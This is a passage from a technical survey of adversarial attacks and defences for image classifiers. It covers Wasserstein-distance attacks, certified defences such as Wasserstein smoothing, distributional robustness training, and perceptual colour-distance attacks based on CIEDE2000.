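| Blur, kernel 3 pixels wide | 98.6% | 88.0% | 35.1% | 69.5% |
| Blur, kernel 7 pixels wide | 62.4% | 58.4% | 15.4% | 24.7% |

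Training clearly helped only with blurred CIFAR-10 photographs, most of all at the smallest kernel width, where accuracy rose from 35.1% to 69.5%. It also gave a modest gain on the largest CIFAR-10 rotation. Almost everywhere else the trained network did worse, largely because it was less accurate to begin with. Many of the tests left little room for improvement, since shifts hardly reduce the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy.

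One of the two explanations Hu and colleagues offer is that their defence covers too small a radius. Shifting an MNIST digit by 5% produces an average Wasserstein distance of 1.0, and at about that distance their attack cut the trained network's accuracy to 14%. Better training methods might extend the defence to ordinary shifts.

The other explanation is that the Wasserstein ball contains too many kinds of perturbation. A shift moves all the mass the same way and a blur spreads it evenly outwards, but the ball also includes every irregular rearrangement at the same Wasserstein distance. A network trained on the worst of these may learn little about shifts and blurs. Hu and colleagues suggest requiring neighbouring pixels to move in similar ways. One such requirement would limit the variance of the moves across the transport plan, but it is not convex and does not fit into the projection.

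The 5-by-5 transport plans also limit movement to two pixels along a row or column. A shift by 20% of the width is between five and seven pixels on these images, so no attack with such a plan could produce one, however large its budget. The networks' training included no large shifts.

The algorithm may also partly explain the success with blur. Hu and colleagues trained on images from a Sinkhorn projection with an entropy term, which Wu and colleagues say blurs edges, so the training images may have resembled the blurred test images. This can't be the full explanation, though, because the same training did not help with blurred digits.

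### Later attacks

Few later papers have developed the image attack further. Subramanyam's *Sinkhorn Adversarial Attack and Defense* took the opposite approach to brightness. Its attack uses unbalanced transport, which replaces the strict conditions on row and column totals with penalties, so the two images no longer need the same total mass. The attack reduced accuracy to 0.0% on both Wong and colleagues' trained MNIST network and Hu and colleagues' trained CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy had levelled off at about 43%. Subramanyam warns that the new distance is not comparable with the earlier ones, so these figures don't show that the networks fail inside the original ball.

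Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, made the search smaller by describing a change as flows between adjacent pixels, so that moving mass three pixels counts as three flows of one pixel. An MNIST digit needs only 1,512 flows, far fewer than the entries of a full transport plan. The least total flow equals the Wasserstein distance if distance between pixels is measured along rows and columns. In first experiments the attack ran about 160 times faster than Wong and colleagues', but its perturbations were about 1.2 times larger. Wegel and colleagues had not yet evaluated it thoroughly or compared it with either of the 2020 attacks.

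*Internal Wasserstein Distance for Adversarial Attack and Defense* (2021) argues that moving mass across a whole image can misjudge similarity when two patches swap places, so it compares the collections of patches in the two images instead. *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers* (2021) alters an image's internal representation in a generative network while keeping the Wasserstein distance to the original small. The changes concentrate around edges, so outlines can arise without projected Sinkhorn, though this attack does not edit pixels directly. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applies the Wasserstein distance to attacks on time series.

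Not all researchers who test with these attacks have adopted the corrections. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) uses the exact projection to test CIFAR-10 networks against a threat they were not trained on. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022), published two years after the corrections, still follows Wong and colleagues' settings with ε = 0.1. Some recent work uses Wasserstein distance to compare whole distributions of data instead of individual images. In *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025), for example, the mass being moved is probability, not pixel brightness.

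## Guarantees under the Wasserstein distance, for one image and for a data distribution

The attacks of 2020 broke networks that had looked robust, and a better attack could lower today's robustness figures. A certificate avoids this problem because it also covers changes that no attack has found. Researchers could already certify some networks against small ℓ∞ changes in 2019, but *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* explained why the usual methods give no guarantee under the Wasserstein distance.

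### Why bounds on single pixels fail

Many certification methods start with an interval for each pixel, from the lowest to the highest value the pixel can take inside the ball. They carry these intervals through the network layer by layer to get a range for each label's score. If the lowest possible score of the correct label is above the highest possible score of every other label, the network labels every image in the ball correctly. This approach suits ℓ∞ because an ℓ∞ ball contains exactly the images whose pixel values all lie within their intervals.

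In a uniform mid-grey picture of CIFAR-10 size, each of the 3,072 pixel values holds 1/3,072 of the mass. Moving all of one value's mass to its neighbours changes the picture by a Wasserstein distance of about 0.0003, and so does drawing in enough mass to turn that value white. With a budget of 0.1, every value can reach both black and white, so every interval covers the full range. The attacker can make only about 300 of these changes at once, but the intervals do not include that limit. Together they allow every possible picture, so a guarantee based on them would require the classifier to give every picture the same label, which no useful classifier does.

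Wong and colleagues found that another part of the existing methods can be adapted. This part requires the largest value that a weighted sum of pixels can take inside the ball, which a simplified version of their Sinkhorn algorithm can compute. But the methods still use intervals to bound the units inside the network, and Wong and colleagues concluded that certified defences would need fundamentally new techniques.

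### Wasserstein smoothing

*Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) gave the first certified defence against Wasserstein attacks. It relies on the flows between adjacent pixels that Wegel and colleagues later used in their attack. Each pair of neighbours has one signed number, the mass that moves from one to the other. A pixel's new value is its old value plus what flows in, minus what flows out.

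Suppose a row of three pixels changes from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). A mass of 0.2 crosses each of the two boundaries, so the total flow and the Wasserstein distance are both 0.4. Only one flow produces a given change in a single row, but a two-dimensional image allows many, because mass can take different routes or go round in circles. The Wasserstein distance is then the smallest total flow, with distances between pixels measured along rows and columns. This total is the flow's ℓ1 norm, the sum of its absolute values. Every image in the Wasserstein ball therefore corresponds to a flow in an ℓ1 ball, for which certificates already existed.

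The one they adapted is randomised smoothing, which replaces a classifier with a vote:

1. Draw a random flow for every pair of adjacent pixels, from a Laplace distribution with standard deviation σ, and apply it to the image.
2. Run an ordinary classifier on the noisy image.
3. Repeat with fresh noise and return the label that wins most often.

The certificate comes from the shape of the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−√2|t|/σ). Flows add, so an attack followed by noise has the same effect as noise centred on a different point. If the attacker's total flow is s, the probability of any set of noisy images changes by a factor of at most exp(√2s/σ). Let q be the winning label's share of the votes. After the attack, this share is at least q · exp(−√2s/σ), and the other labels together have at most (1 − q) · exp(√2s/σ). The original label still wins as long as

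q ≥ (1 − q) · exp(2√2s/σ)

The attacks measure distance between pixels in a straight line, and a route along rows and columns is at most √2 times as long. Substituting s = √2ρ and solving for ρ gives the certified radius:

ρ = (σ/4) · ln( q / (1 − q) )

With σ = 0.01, a 90% share certifies a radius of 0.0055 and a 99% share certifies 0.0115. A larger σ certifies a larger radius for the same q, but the added noise makes the images harder to classify, which lowers q. Levine and Feizi used 10,000 noisy copies of each image to estimate a lower bound on q with 95% confidence, so each certificate also holds with 95% confidence.

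### Certified radii and attack budgets

The median certified radius in the next table is the largest radius at which at least half the test images have a certificate for the correct label.

| Dataset | Noise σ | Accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.005 | 98.7% | 0.0101 |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 98.0% | 0.0132 |
| MNIST | 0.02 | 94.0% | 0.0095 |
| MNIST | 0.05 | 74.2% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00005 | 87.0% | 0.000101 |
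| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 83.4% | 0.000179 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0002 | 77.6% | 0.000223 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 61.7% | 0.000127 |

The number of votes limits the radius at the lowest noise level on each dataset. Even if all 10,000 votes agree, the lower bound on q is only 0.9997, and the formula gives a radius of about 2.03σ. This is 0.0101 for σ = 0.005 and 0.000101 for σ = 0.00005, as in the table. More votes would increase the radius slowly, since it grows with the logarithm of their number.

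Adding Laplace noise directly to the pixels also gives a Wasserstein certificate, because moving a unit of mass changes the pixels by at most two units in total. The best median radius on MNIST with this method is 0.0062, less than half the radius with noise in the flows. Flow noise also distorts the image less. In a square patch of k by k pixels, independent pixel noise adds k²σ² to the variance of the patch's total brightness. Noise in flows within the patch cancels out, so flow noise adds only 4kσ², from the flows across the patch's edge.

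These radii are tiny. On a digit made of 100 white pixels, a radius of 0.0132 is enough to move little more than one of them by one pixel. On the grey CIFAR-10 picture, 0.000223 is too small to move all of a single value to a neighbouring pixel. The original attack used budgets of 0.5 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, which are about 38 and 450 times as large.

Levine and Feizi also ran the original attack on their own MNIST network. The network resisted it better than an unprotected one, but the median radius at which the attack succeeded was about a hundred times the certified radius. They called for better certificates and better attacks, since weakness in either could explain the gap. On CIFAR-10, the weakness of the attack explains much of it. At ε = 0.001, only four or five times the certified radius, the exact attack by Wu and colleagues fools an ordinary network on most photographs. On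 MNIST, an ordinary network still classifies most digits correctly under the same attack at ε = 0.1, so a larger gap remains there. Neither comparison is exact, because a smoothed network should be harder to attack than an ordinary one.

### Certifying the flows directly

Wegel and colleagues used the same flows without the random votes. They write any other image as R + Af, where R is a fixed reference image, f is a list of flows, and A is a fixed matrix of zeros, ones and minus ones. If a network's first layer multiplies the image by weights W and adds b, the same layer applied to flows has weights WA and adds WR + b. The result is an ordinary network that takes f as input, and any existing ℓ1 certification program can process it.

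This avoids the problem with intervals, because the interval for a first-layer unit's input can be narrow even though the interval for a pixel is useless. Each entry of WA is the difference between a unit's weights on two adjacent pixels. If those weights are 0.5 and 0.4, moving a mass of 0.01 between the pixels changes the unit's input by only 0.001, even if one pixel ends up empty. Within a budget ε, measured along rows and columns, the input can change by no more than ε times the largest such difference.

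The ℓ1 ball of flows includes some that would make pixels negative. Excluding them leaves a polytope (a shape with flat sides), which takes longer to check but gives larger radii. In one example with a linear classifier, the radius grew by a factor of about 1.6. If the certification program is also complete, meaning it always finds a proof where one exists, the radius is exact.

Wegel and colleagues tried an incomplete program on a three-layer network and 100 MNIST digits. The choice among six reference images hardly affected the average radius but mattered for individual digits, so they took the best result for each digit. Their radii were about four times those of Wasserstein smoothing at a similar accuracy. They do not claim that their method is better in general, because the program scales very badly with network depth, whereas smoothing works at any depth.

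### When the data distribution moves

A second line of research applies the Wasserstein distance to whole datasets, with probability in place of brightness. Each of N test images has weight 1/N, and a transport plan moves images to altered images. The cost of a move is the distance between the two, usually under ℓ2 or ℓ∞, and it is infinite if the label changes. For a data distribution P and an altered distribution Q,

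Wₚ(P, Q) = ( minimum over plans of the average of d(x, x′)ᵖ )^(1/p)

With p = 2, the budget limits the root mean square of the changes over the dataset. As p goes to infinity, it limits the largest change, so every image has the same limit. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, note that in this case training against the worst distribution is the same as the per-image adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

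The attacker is stronger when the limit is shared across the dataset than when it applies to each image separately. Suppose a dataset has two photographs, and under ℓ∞ the nearest misclassified images are 2 levels from the first and 10 levels from the second. With a limit of 8 levels per image, the attacker can change only the first answer, so accuracy is 50%. With a Wasserstein limit of 8 and p = 2, the mean squared distance can be as high as 8² = 64. Changing both answers requires only (4 + 100)/2 = 52, so accuracy falls to 0%.

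Individual images no longer have their own limits. With the same budget, an attacker could change every value by 16 levels in a quarter of the images, or replace about one image in a thousand with any picture. The replacements would keep the original images' labels, whatever they showed. The threat model permits such extreme changes, although an attacker who wants as many errors as possible has little use for them, since small changes use less of the budget.

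### A guarantee for the average loss

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, turned the limit on distance into a price. For each image x, the attacker chooses the altered image x′ that maximises

L(θ, x′, y) − ψ · d(x, x′)²

where ψ is the price of moving, which they write as γ. Let φ be the average of these maxima over the dataset. For any price, the worst average loss within a budget ε is at most

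ψε² + φ

and the lowest value of this bound over all prices is the worst loss itself. The trainer can therefore attack each image separately and still obtain a statement about the whole distribution.

The penalty also removes the local peaks where PGD can get stuck, provided that the loss is smooth and the penalty weight ψ is high enough. The penalty then curves downwards faster than the loss can curve upwards, so the attacker's problem has a single peak, which ordinary gradient ascent finds. Training took five to ten times as long as usual, about the same as other adversarial training.

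A high penalty keeps the changes small, so the method gives small to moderate robustness, as its paper states. The method also rules out the common ReLU unit, which passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero, because its sharp corner makes the loss too rough. Smoother units avoid this problem. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* points out that a given penalty corresponds to some budget, but not necessarily the one the trainer intended.

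The guarantee bounds the average loss, so it limits the error rate but does not certify any particular photograph. The usual cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, and for a wrong answer it is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the worst-case average loss is 0.2, the model is wrong on at most 29% of the data.

Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, added an entropy term to the distance between distributions. Without this term, the worst distribution usually consists of isolated points, which is implausible if the real data vary continuously. The term spreads the worst distribution out and replaces the search for a single worst point with a smooth average that favours high losses, which makes the problem manageable for many more loss functions. It is part of the definition of which distributions to guard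 against, whereas the entropy term in the projected Sinkhorn attack was only an approximation. They report better results on new data than ordinary Wasserstein methods in stock-ordering, investment and image-classification problems. Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, developed sampling algorithms that also return the worst distribution, which users can turn into stress tests.

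### Attacking and training with a shared budget

According to Bai and colleagues, researchers who trained networks against distributional threats still tested them with per-image attacks until 2023. Bai and colleagues' own attack divides the perturbation budget among images according to their loss gradients. For p = 2 and the ℓ∞ norm, the best small step changes every value in an image by ε · g/Υ, where g is the sum of the absolute values of the image's loss gradient and Υ is the root mean square of g over the dataset. Images whose loss rises fastest therefore change most. When p is infinite, the attack becomes ordinary PGD.

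The attack's strength depended heavily on the choice of loss. Once an image is misclassified, the attacker should stop using budget on it, but cross-entropy keeps rewarding further changes. Bai and colleagues therefore used a loss based on the margin between the two highest scores and set it to zero for misclassified images. They tested CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels. Average accuracy was 57.7% under AutoAttack, a standard set of per-image attacks. The distributional attack has a more permissive threat model, yet accuracy under it was higher, at 61.3% with cross-entropy and 79.0% with the unmodified margin loss. With the new loss, accuracy fell to 45.5%.

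They also derived a fast estimate of how much accuracy a network keeps under attack. On one type of network, it took about half a second for 100 images, while AutoAttack took 401 seconds. They call the estimate a lower bound, but it holds only as the budget shrinks towards zero. At 8 levels, the estimate was higher than the measured accuracy for some networks, so it is not a certificate at the budgets people normally use.

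The 2025 paper on distributional training uses this attack to fine-tune networks that already resist per-image attacks. The training objective is the loss on original images plus six times the disagreement between the predictions on original and altered images. The correct share of the budget for one batch depends on all the other batches, so the training procedure estimates Υ from a random tenth of the training set before each batch, and gives batches with larger gradients a larger budget. Fine-tuning lasted at most 20 passes through 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the best configuration for each of five networks, with p = 2 for the distributional attack.

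| Data used in the original training | Per-image accuracy, before → after | Distributional accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only, older network | 57.1% → 60.0% | 43.0% → 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 only, newer network | 60.1% → 62.1% | 43.8% → 53.4% |
| Additional photographs | 66.4% → 63.4% | 51.0% → 52.1% |
| 20 million synthetic images, first network | 70.9% → 68.7% | 53.2% → 58.0% |
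| 20 million synthetic images, second network | 70.6% → 69.2% | 52.1% → 55.9% |

Distributional accuracy rose in all five networks, but the three that had been trained with extra data lost some of their per-image robustness. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by one to four points in all five.

Attacking images one at a time may also change them more than necessary. Suppose an attack turns photograph A into A′ and B into B′, but A is closer to B′ and B is closer to A′. Turning A into B′ and B into A′ would produce the same altered dataset with smaller changes. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, proved that standard adversarial training has this inefficiency unless the adversary's freedom is severely restricted. They train a single map that moves all the data and avoids this inefficiency by construction, and report better robustness than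 standard adversarial training.

### High loss and wrong answers

Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, question whether the worst-case loss is the right quantity. They proved that it ranks every pair of classifiers in the same order as the worst-case error rate only if the loss just counts errors, apart from a scale factor and a constant for each label. Cross-entropy does not meet this condition. With ten labels, a classifier that is always right but gives all ten nearly equal scores has a loss of about ln 10, or 2.3. A classifier that always splits nearly all the probability between the correct label and one wrong label, slightly favouring the wrong one, has a loss of about 0.69. The second classifier has the lower loss, although it is never right. Le and colleagues also found pairs of real CIFAR-10 networks that the two criteria rank in opposite orders.

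For each image, the attack searches directly for a nearby misclassified one. It follows the gradient towards the most likely wrong labels, then repeatedly halves the last step to get close to the boundary. A linear program then allocates the budget across images. It can move part of an image's weight and leave the rest in place, but an optimal solution needs to split at most one image, so the gain must come mainly from finding closer errors and choosing which images to move.

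The next table gives the accuracy of one network per dataset under ℓ∞, with a budget of 8 levels for the CIFAR sets and 4 for ImageNet. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 65.5% | 52.9% |
| AutoAttack, per image | 55.5% | 27.7% | 25.3% |
| Bai and colleagues, p = 2 | 46.7% | 14.5% | 15.3% |
| Le and colleagues, p = 2 | 25.2% | 4.1% | 2.7% |

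The 2023 attack missed many of the errors it could have caused within its budget, much as the first per-image Wasserstein attack had. The distributional accuracies after fine-tuning also come from that older attack, so they are probably too high.

The lower figures also depend on larger changes to some images. The search takes up to 16 steps, each a quarter of the budget, so it can alter a CIFAR photograph by as much as 32 levels per value and keep the average within the budget by leaving other photographs unchanged. An average of 8 levels over the dataset therefore does not guarantee that people would miss the change in a given picture.

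## Attacks that minimise perceptual colour distance

Other attacks work on single images and measure each change by how different the colours look. They usually use CIEDE2000, a formula that the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) published in 2001. It comes from industries such as textiles and paint, where manufacturers want a single number to decide whether a batch matches its standard.

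### Why equal RGB steps look unequal

An RGB triple sets how much red, green and blue light a screen emits. Green light contributes about ten times as much to perceived brightness as blue light. Perceived brightness also increases less than proportionally with added light, and people notice a given colour change less in vivid colours than in greys.

*Development of colour-difference formulae* (Luo, 2002) describes an early measurement of the mismatch between distance on a colour diagram and perceived difference. In 1942, MacAdam published about 10,000 colour matches by a single observer around 25 reference colours. He drew an ellipse around each reference colour through colours that looked equally different from it. On the CIE's 1931 colour diagram, which specifies colours by the light they contain, the ellipses in the green region were at least ten times the size of those in the blue. If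 distance on the diagram matched appearance, all 25 would have been circles of the same size.

The CIE introduced the CIELAB colour space in 1976 to reduce this unevenness. Converting an ordinary image file takes three steps. The first undoes the encoding that files use for brightness: a value c between 0 and 1 becomes ((c + 0.055)/1.055)^2.4, or c/12.92 if c is below about 0.04. The second mixes the resulting amounts of light, R, G and B, into three standard quantities:

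X = 0.412R + 0.358G + 0.180B

Y = 0.213R + 0.715G + 0.072B

Z = 0.019R + 0.119G + 0.950B

The third divides each by its value for white (0.950, 1 and 1.089), takes roughly the cube root, f, and forms differences:

L = 116 f(Y) − 16

a = 500 ( f(X) − f(Y) )

b = 200 ( f(Y) − f(Z) )

L is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The value of a runs from green to red and that of b from blue to yellow, and both are zero for grey. For very dark colours, where a ratio is below about 0.0089, a straight line replaces the cube root. Image files often don't record how the camera defined its colours, so *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) assumes the common sRGB standard and daylight white, as these formulas do.

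### The CIEDE2000 formula

The simplest CIELAB colour difference is the straight-line distance between two points. It still fits viewers' judgements poorly, especially for small differences, so CIEDE2000 adds five corrections. It describes each colour by its lightness L, its chroma C (the distance from grey) and its hue h (an angle around the grey axis):

C = √(a′² + b²), with a′ = (1 + G)·a

ΔH = 2√(C₁C₂) · sin(Δh/2)

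ΔE = √( (ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R_T · (ΔC/S_C) · (ΔH/S_H) )

ΔH turns the hue angle into a distance, since a turn of ten degrees matters more for a vivid colour than for a greyish one. With bars for the averages of the two colours, the corrections are

G = 0.5 · (1 − √( C̄⁷/(C̄⁷ + 25⁷) )), with chroma taken from the original a and b

S_L = 1 + 0.015(L̄ − 50)² / √(20 + (L̄ − 50)²)

S_C = 1 + 0.045C̄

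S_H = 1 + 0.015C̄T

T = 1 − 0.17cos(h̄ − 30°) + 0.24cos(2h̄) + 0.32cos(3h̄ + 6°) − 0.20cos(4h̄ − 63°)

R_T = −2√( C̄⁷/(C̄⁷ + 25⁷) ) · sin( 60° · exp(−((h̄ − 275°)/25°)²) )

| Correction | Purpose | Size |
|---|---|---|
| G | Stretches the green–red axis near grey, where CIELAB understates differences | Up to 0.5 |
| S_L | Reduces the weight of lightness differences in dark and light colours | 1 at mid-grey, about 1.75 at black or white |
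| S_C | Reduces the weight of chroma differences in vivid colours | 1 at grey, 5.5 at a chroma of 100 |
| S_H | Does the same for hue differences, by an amount that depends on the hue | 1 at grey |
| R_T | Tilts the region of equal-looking colours in the blues | Near zero except around a hue of 275° |

The full formula also divides each difference by a constant k, which is 1 outside the textile industry. Luo explains that the rotation term R_T is needed because the experimental ellipses for most colours point towards grey, but those for blue don't. Seven separate studies found the same tilt in the blue ellipses.

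The formula is easy to program incorrectly. Sharma, Wu and Dalal (2005), in *The CIEDE2000 Color-Difference Formula*, found errors in several published programs that had all passed the CIE's worked examples. Their test list includes two blues with a difference of 2.04. A program that drops the signs of ΔC and ΔH gives 1.00 for the same pair, because the rotation term then lowers the result instead of raising it.

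### A green change and a blue change of 15 levels

*Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2019) shows a patch of vivid green, RGB (15, 240, 15), with random noise of up to 15 levels. The noise is visible when added to the green channel but not when added to the blue. Changing each channel by 15 levels shows how the colour-distance formula accounts for this. The original green has CIELAB coordinates (83.2, −81.6, 78.2).

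| | Green raised by 15 | Blue raised by 15 |
|---|---|---|
| New RGB colour | (15, 255, 15) | (15, 240, 30) |
| Length of the RGB change | 15 | 15 |
| New CIELAB colour | (87.8, −85.5, 82.1) | (83.2, −81.2, 76.1) |
| ΔL/S_L | 4.65/1.53 = 3.04 | 0.03/1.49 = 0.02 |
| ΔC/S_C | 5.49/6.21 = 0.88 | −1.75/6.05 = −0.29 |
| ΔH/S_H | −0.05/3.34 = −0.01 | 1.26/3.27 = 0.38 |
| CIELAB distance | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| CIEDE2000 | 3.2 | 0.48 |

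The two changes have the same size under every ℓp norm, but their CIEDE2000 values differ by a factor of more than six, mostly because of lightness. The green step adds about 150 times as much to luminance (Y) as the blue step, partly because blue has a small weight in Y and partly because a step from 15 to 30 adds very little light.

Rony and colleagues give the usual interpretation of the scale. People cannot see a difference below 1, notice one between 1 and 2 on close inspection, and notice one between 2 and 10 at a glance. Above 10, they see two different colours. By this interpretation, the green change is obvious and the blue one is invisible.

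The thresholds are only a rule of thumb. Luo rates formulas on an index of disagreement with viewers, where 30 means an error of roughly 30%. CIEDE2000 scores 32.6 on the combined data to which its designers fitted it, and plain CIELAB scores 56.3. Luo also warns that colour-difference formulas hold only under the CIE's reference viewing conditions. Sample size, the gap between samples, the background and the light level all affect what people see, and most of the experiments used large samples under fluorescent lamps. The BSI standard, *Colorimetry CIEDE2000 colour difference formula*, covers objects that reflect or transmit light, and displays only when they simulate such objects. Someone zooming in on a photograph on a bright phone sees it under quite different conditions.

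### PerC-C&W and PerC-AL

CIEDE2000 compares two colours, whereas an attack needs one score for a whole image. Zhao and colleagues calculate ΔE at every pixel and take the ℓ2 norm of the results:

D(x, x′) = √( ΔE₁² + ΔE₂² + … + ΔEₙ² )

Their photographs are 299 × 299 pixels, so dividing the score by 299 gives the root mean square difference per pixel. A score of 33 can come from a difference of 0.11 at every pixel, or from a difference of 10 at about 11 pixels and none elsewhere. A viewer might well notice the second.

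Their first attack, PerC-C&W, puts this score into Carlini and Wagner's minimum-distance attack, which they shorten to C&W:

minimise D(x, x′) + λ · f(x′)

Here λ is Carlini and Wagner's constant c, and f is their penalty. The attack also has a confidence setting, κ. With κ = 0 the attack only has to change the classifier's answer, while with κ = 40 a wrong label's score must exceed the correct label's by 40.

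The search for λ makes this slow, because the best value varies a great deal from image to image. PerC-AL, the second attack, has no λ. It starts from the original image and repeats the following steps:

1. If the classifier still gives the right answer, move the image a fixed distance in the direction that most favours a wrong one.
2. If the classifier is already wrong, move the image a fixed distance in the direction that most reduces D.
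3. Clip the pixels to the valid range and round them to whole levels.

The attack moves the image back and forth across the boundary between correct and incorrect classification, in steps that shrink over time. It returns the misclassified version with the smallest D. It needs no projection, the step that made Wasserstein attacks slow.

### Larger in RGB, smaller in colour distance

Zhao and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a standard photograph classifier, on 1,000 images. They compared their attacks with three others: the original C&W; DDN, which adjusts its ℓ2 budget as it runs; and I-FGSM, which takes repeated sign steps under an ℓ∞ limit. The table gives results for untargeted attacks, which succeed if the classifier outputs any wrong label, at the largest search budget. That budget was nine values of λ with 1,000 iterations each for the two C&W attacks, and 1,000 iterations in total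 for DDN and PerC-AL.

| Attack | ℓ2 | ℓ∞, in levels | Colour distance D | D at κ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 1.94 | 1.02 | 255.92 | 576.06 |
| C&W | 0.41 | 3.74 | 54.17 | 241.92 |
| PerC-C&W | 0.56 | 6.58 | 33.00 | 136.22 |
| DDN | 0.32 | 4.11 | 46.51 | 238.37 |
| PerC-AL | 0.51 | 8.92 | 26.62 | 115.17 |

The supplement's caption labels the first three columns targeted but then describes them as untargeted, which matches the main text. When the attacker had to produce a chosen label, PerC-C&W had a smaller colour distance than C&W (67.79 against 114.36), but a larger ℓ2 length (1.22 against 0.92) and a larger maximum change (15.57 against 8.45 levels). Every attack succeeded on every image in both settings. At κ = 40, the success rate fell to 98.1% for DDN and 99.9% for I-FGSM, while the other three attacks stayed at 100%.

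PerC-C&W therefore changes the RGB values more than C&W does, but changes the perceived colours less. Suppose, for the vivid green patch, that the classifier reacts equally to green and blue, and that a total rise of 20 levels across the two channels is enough to fool it. The smallest change under ℓ2 raises each channel by 10 levels, with a length of 14.1 and a CIEDE2000 difference of 2.1. Raising only blue, by 20 levels, increases the length to 20 but reduces the colour difference to 0.7. An attack that minimises D makes the second kind of change wherever the image allows it.

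At the lowest confidence, the improvement may not be visible. C&W's score of 54.17 is a root mean square of 0.18 per pixel, far below 1, and none of the four minimum-distance and colour attacks in the table changes any value by more than nine levels on average. Zhao and colleagues accept that the gain may be slight when perturbations are small. At κ = 40, the root mean square is 0.81 for C&W and 0.46 for PerC-C&W, so C&W is more likely to leave visible patches. Zhao and colleagues judge their own images more acceptable by comparing examples side by side, which is weaker evidence than ratings from independent viewers.

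### Transfer, JPEG and bit depth

A larger RGB change could also help an adversarial image fool networks other than the one the attacker used. Zhao and colleagues tested the images made for Inception v3 on three other classifiers, using the 767 photographs that all four had originally labelled correctly. The table shows how often the images fooled each classifier at κ = 40.

| Attack | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
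|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 6.3% | 10.6% | 4.2% |
| C&W | 3.1% | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| PerC-C&W | 4.7% | 6.9% | 2.5% |
| DDN | 3.1% | 5.7% | 2.4% |
| PerC-AL | 4.3% | 7.2% | 2.4% |

The colour attacks transfer better than C&W to all three networks, but the gains are small. On ResNet-152, PerC-C&W succeeds with about six more photographs than C&W. More than nine in ten images from each of these four attacks fail to transfer. I-FGSM transfers best, but its changes are much more visible.

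The ranking was similar under two simple defences: JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, and reducing the number of brightness levels. PerC-C&W survived both better than C&W in every test, PerC-AL consistently survived better than DDN, and I-FGSM again did best. The JPEG result is a little surprising, because JPEG usually stores colour more coarsely than brightness, but the colour perturbations probably survived because they were larger in RGB. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a defender could instead reduce the number of levels in a perceptual colour space, which would target the changes their attacks tend to make.

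### Jumps in the formula and errors in the code

Sharma and colleagues had warned against this use of CIEDE2000. They concluded that small jumps in the formula rule out gradient-based design methods. The main jump comes from the average hue. If two hues are almost exactly opposite each other, a tiny change in one shifts their average by 180 degrees, which alters T and R_T.

The jumps did not stop the attacks from working, probably because a small change can take a colour to the opposite side of the hue circle only if the colour is close to grey. A gradient step on a vivid pixel therefore never crosses a jump. For colours within 5 CIELAB units of each other, the jump is less than 0.28, and for colours 1 unit apart it is at most about 0.01.

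Programming errors in PerC-AL's code did more harm. Rony and colleagues ran the code on Sharma and colleagues' test pairs and found that it returned wrong colour differences and gradients. If Zhao and colleagues measured their results with the same code, the colour distances in their tables are also unreliable. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes and the success rates don't depend on this code.

Rony and colleagues' attack, ALMA, adjusts the weight on fooling the classifier at every step. It raises the weight while the classifier is still correct and lowers it once the classifier is wrong. The weight swung sharply in early versions, so ALMA averages each new value with earlier ones. It also sets the first step so that the distance grows by a chosen amount, which lets the same procedure work with ℓ1, ℓ2, SSIM, CIEDE2000 or LPIPS.

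The next table gives the median colour distance, averaged over three networks per dataset, two of them adversarially trained. The C&W version here is in effect PerC-C&W with a correct formula.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| PerC-AL, 1,000 iterations | 2.72 | 3.42 |
| C&W with CIEDE2000, 9 × 1,000 iterations | 0.93 | 1.39 |
| ALMA, 100 iterations | 1.09 | 0.75 |
| ALMA, 1,000 iterations | 0.78 | 0.63 |

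PerC-AL scores far lower here than in its own paper, so these figures can be compared only with one another, and the threshold of 1 for a single pair of colours doesn't apply to them. On ImageNet, ALMA found changes less than a fifth the size of PerC-AL's, so the smallest perturbations in the 2019 results were probably well above the true minimum.

The separate CIFAR-10 results also suggest that protection can carry over from one measure to another. ALMA needed a median colour distance of 0.14 on an ordinary network, 1.58 on one trained against ℓ2 changes and 2.08 on one trained against ℓ∞ changes. Training against either norm thus raised the median distance at least elevenfold, although it included no colour attacks.

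### CIELAB and frequency limits

Bassett, Graves and Reilly (2020), in *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations*, avoid CIEDE2000 because no colour space turns it into an ordinary distance, which makes it computationally intensive to optimise. They use straight-line distance in CIELAB and let each pixel move by at most α. The best small step then moves every pixel exactly α in the direction of its own gradient. The allowed colours for a pixel form a ball, so the attack takes little more computation than a sign step under ℓ∞.

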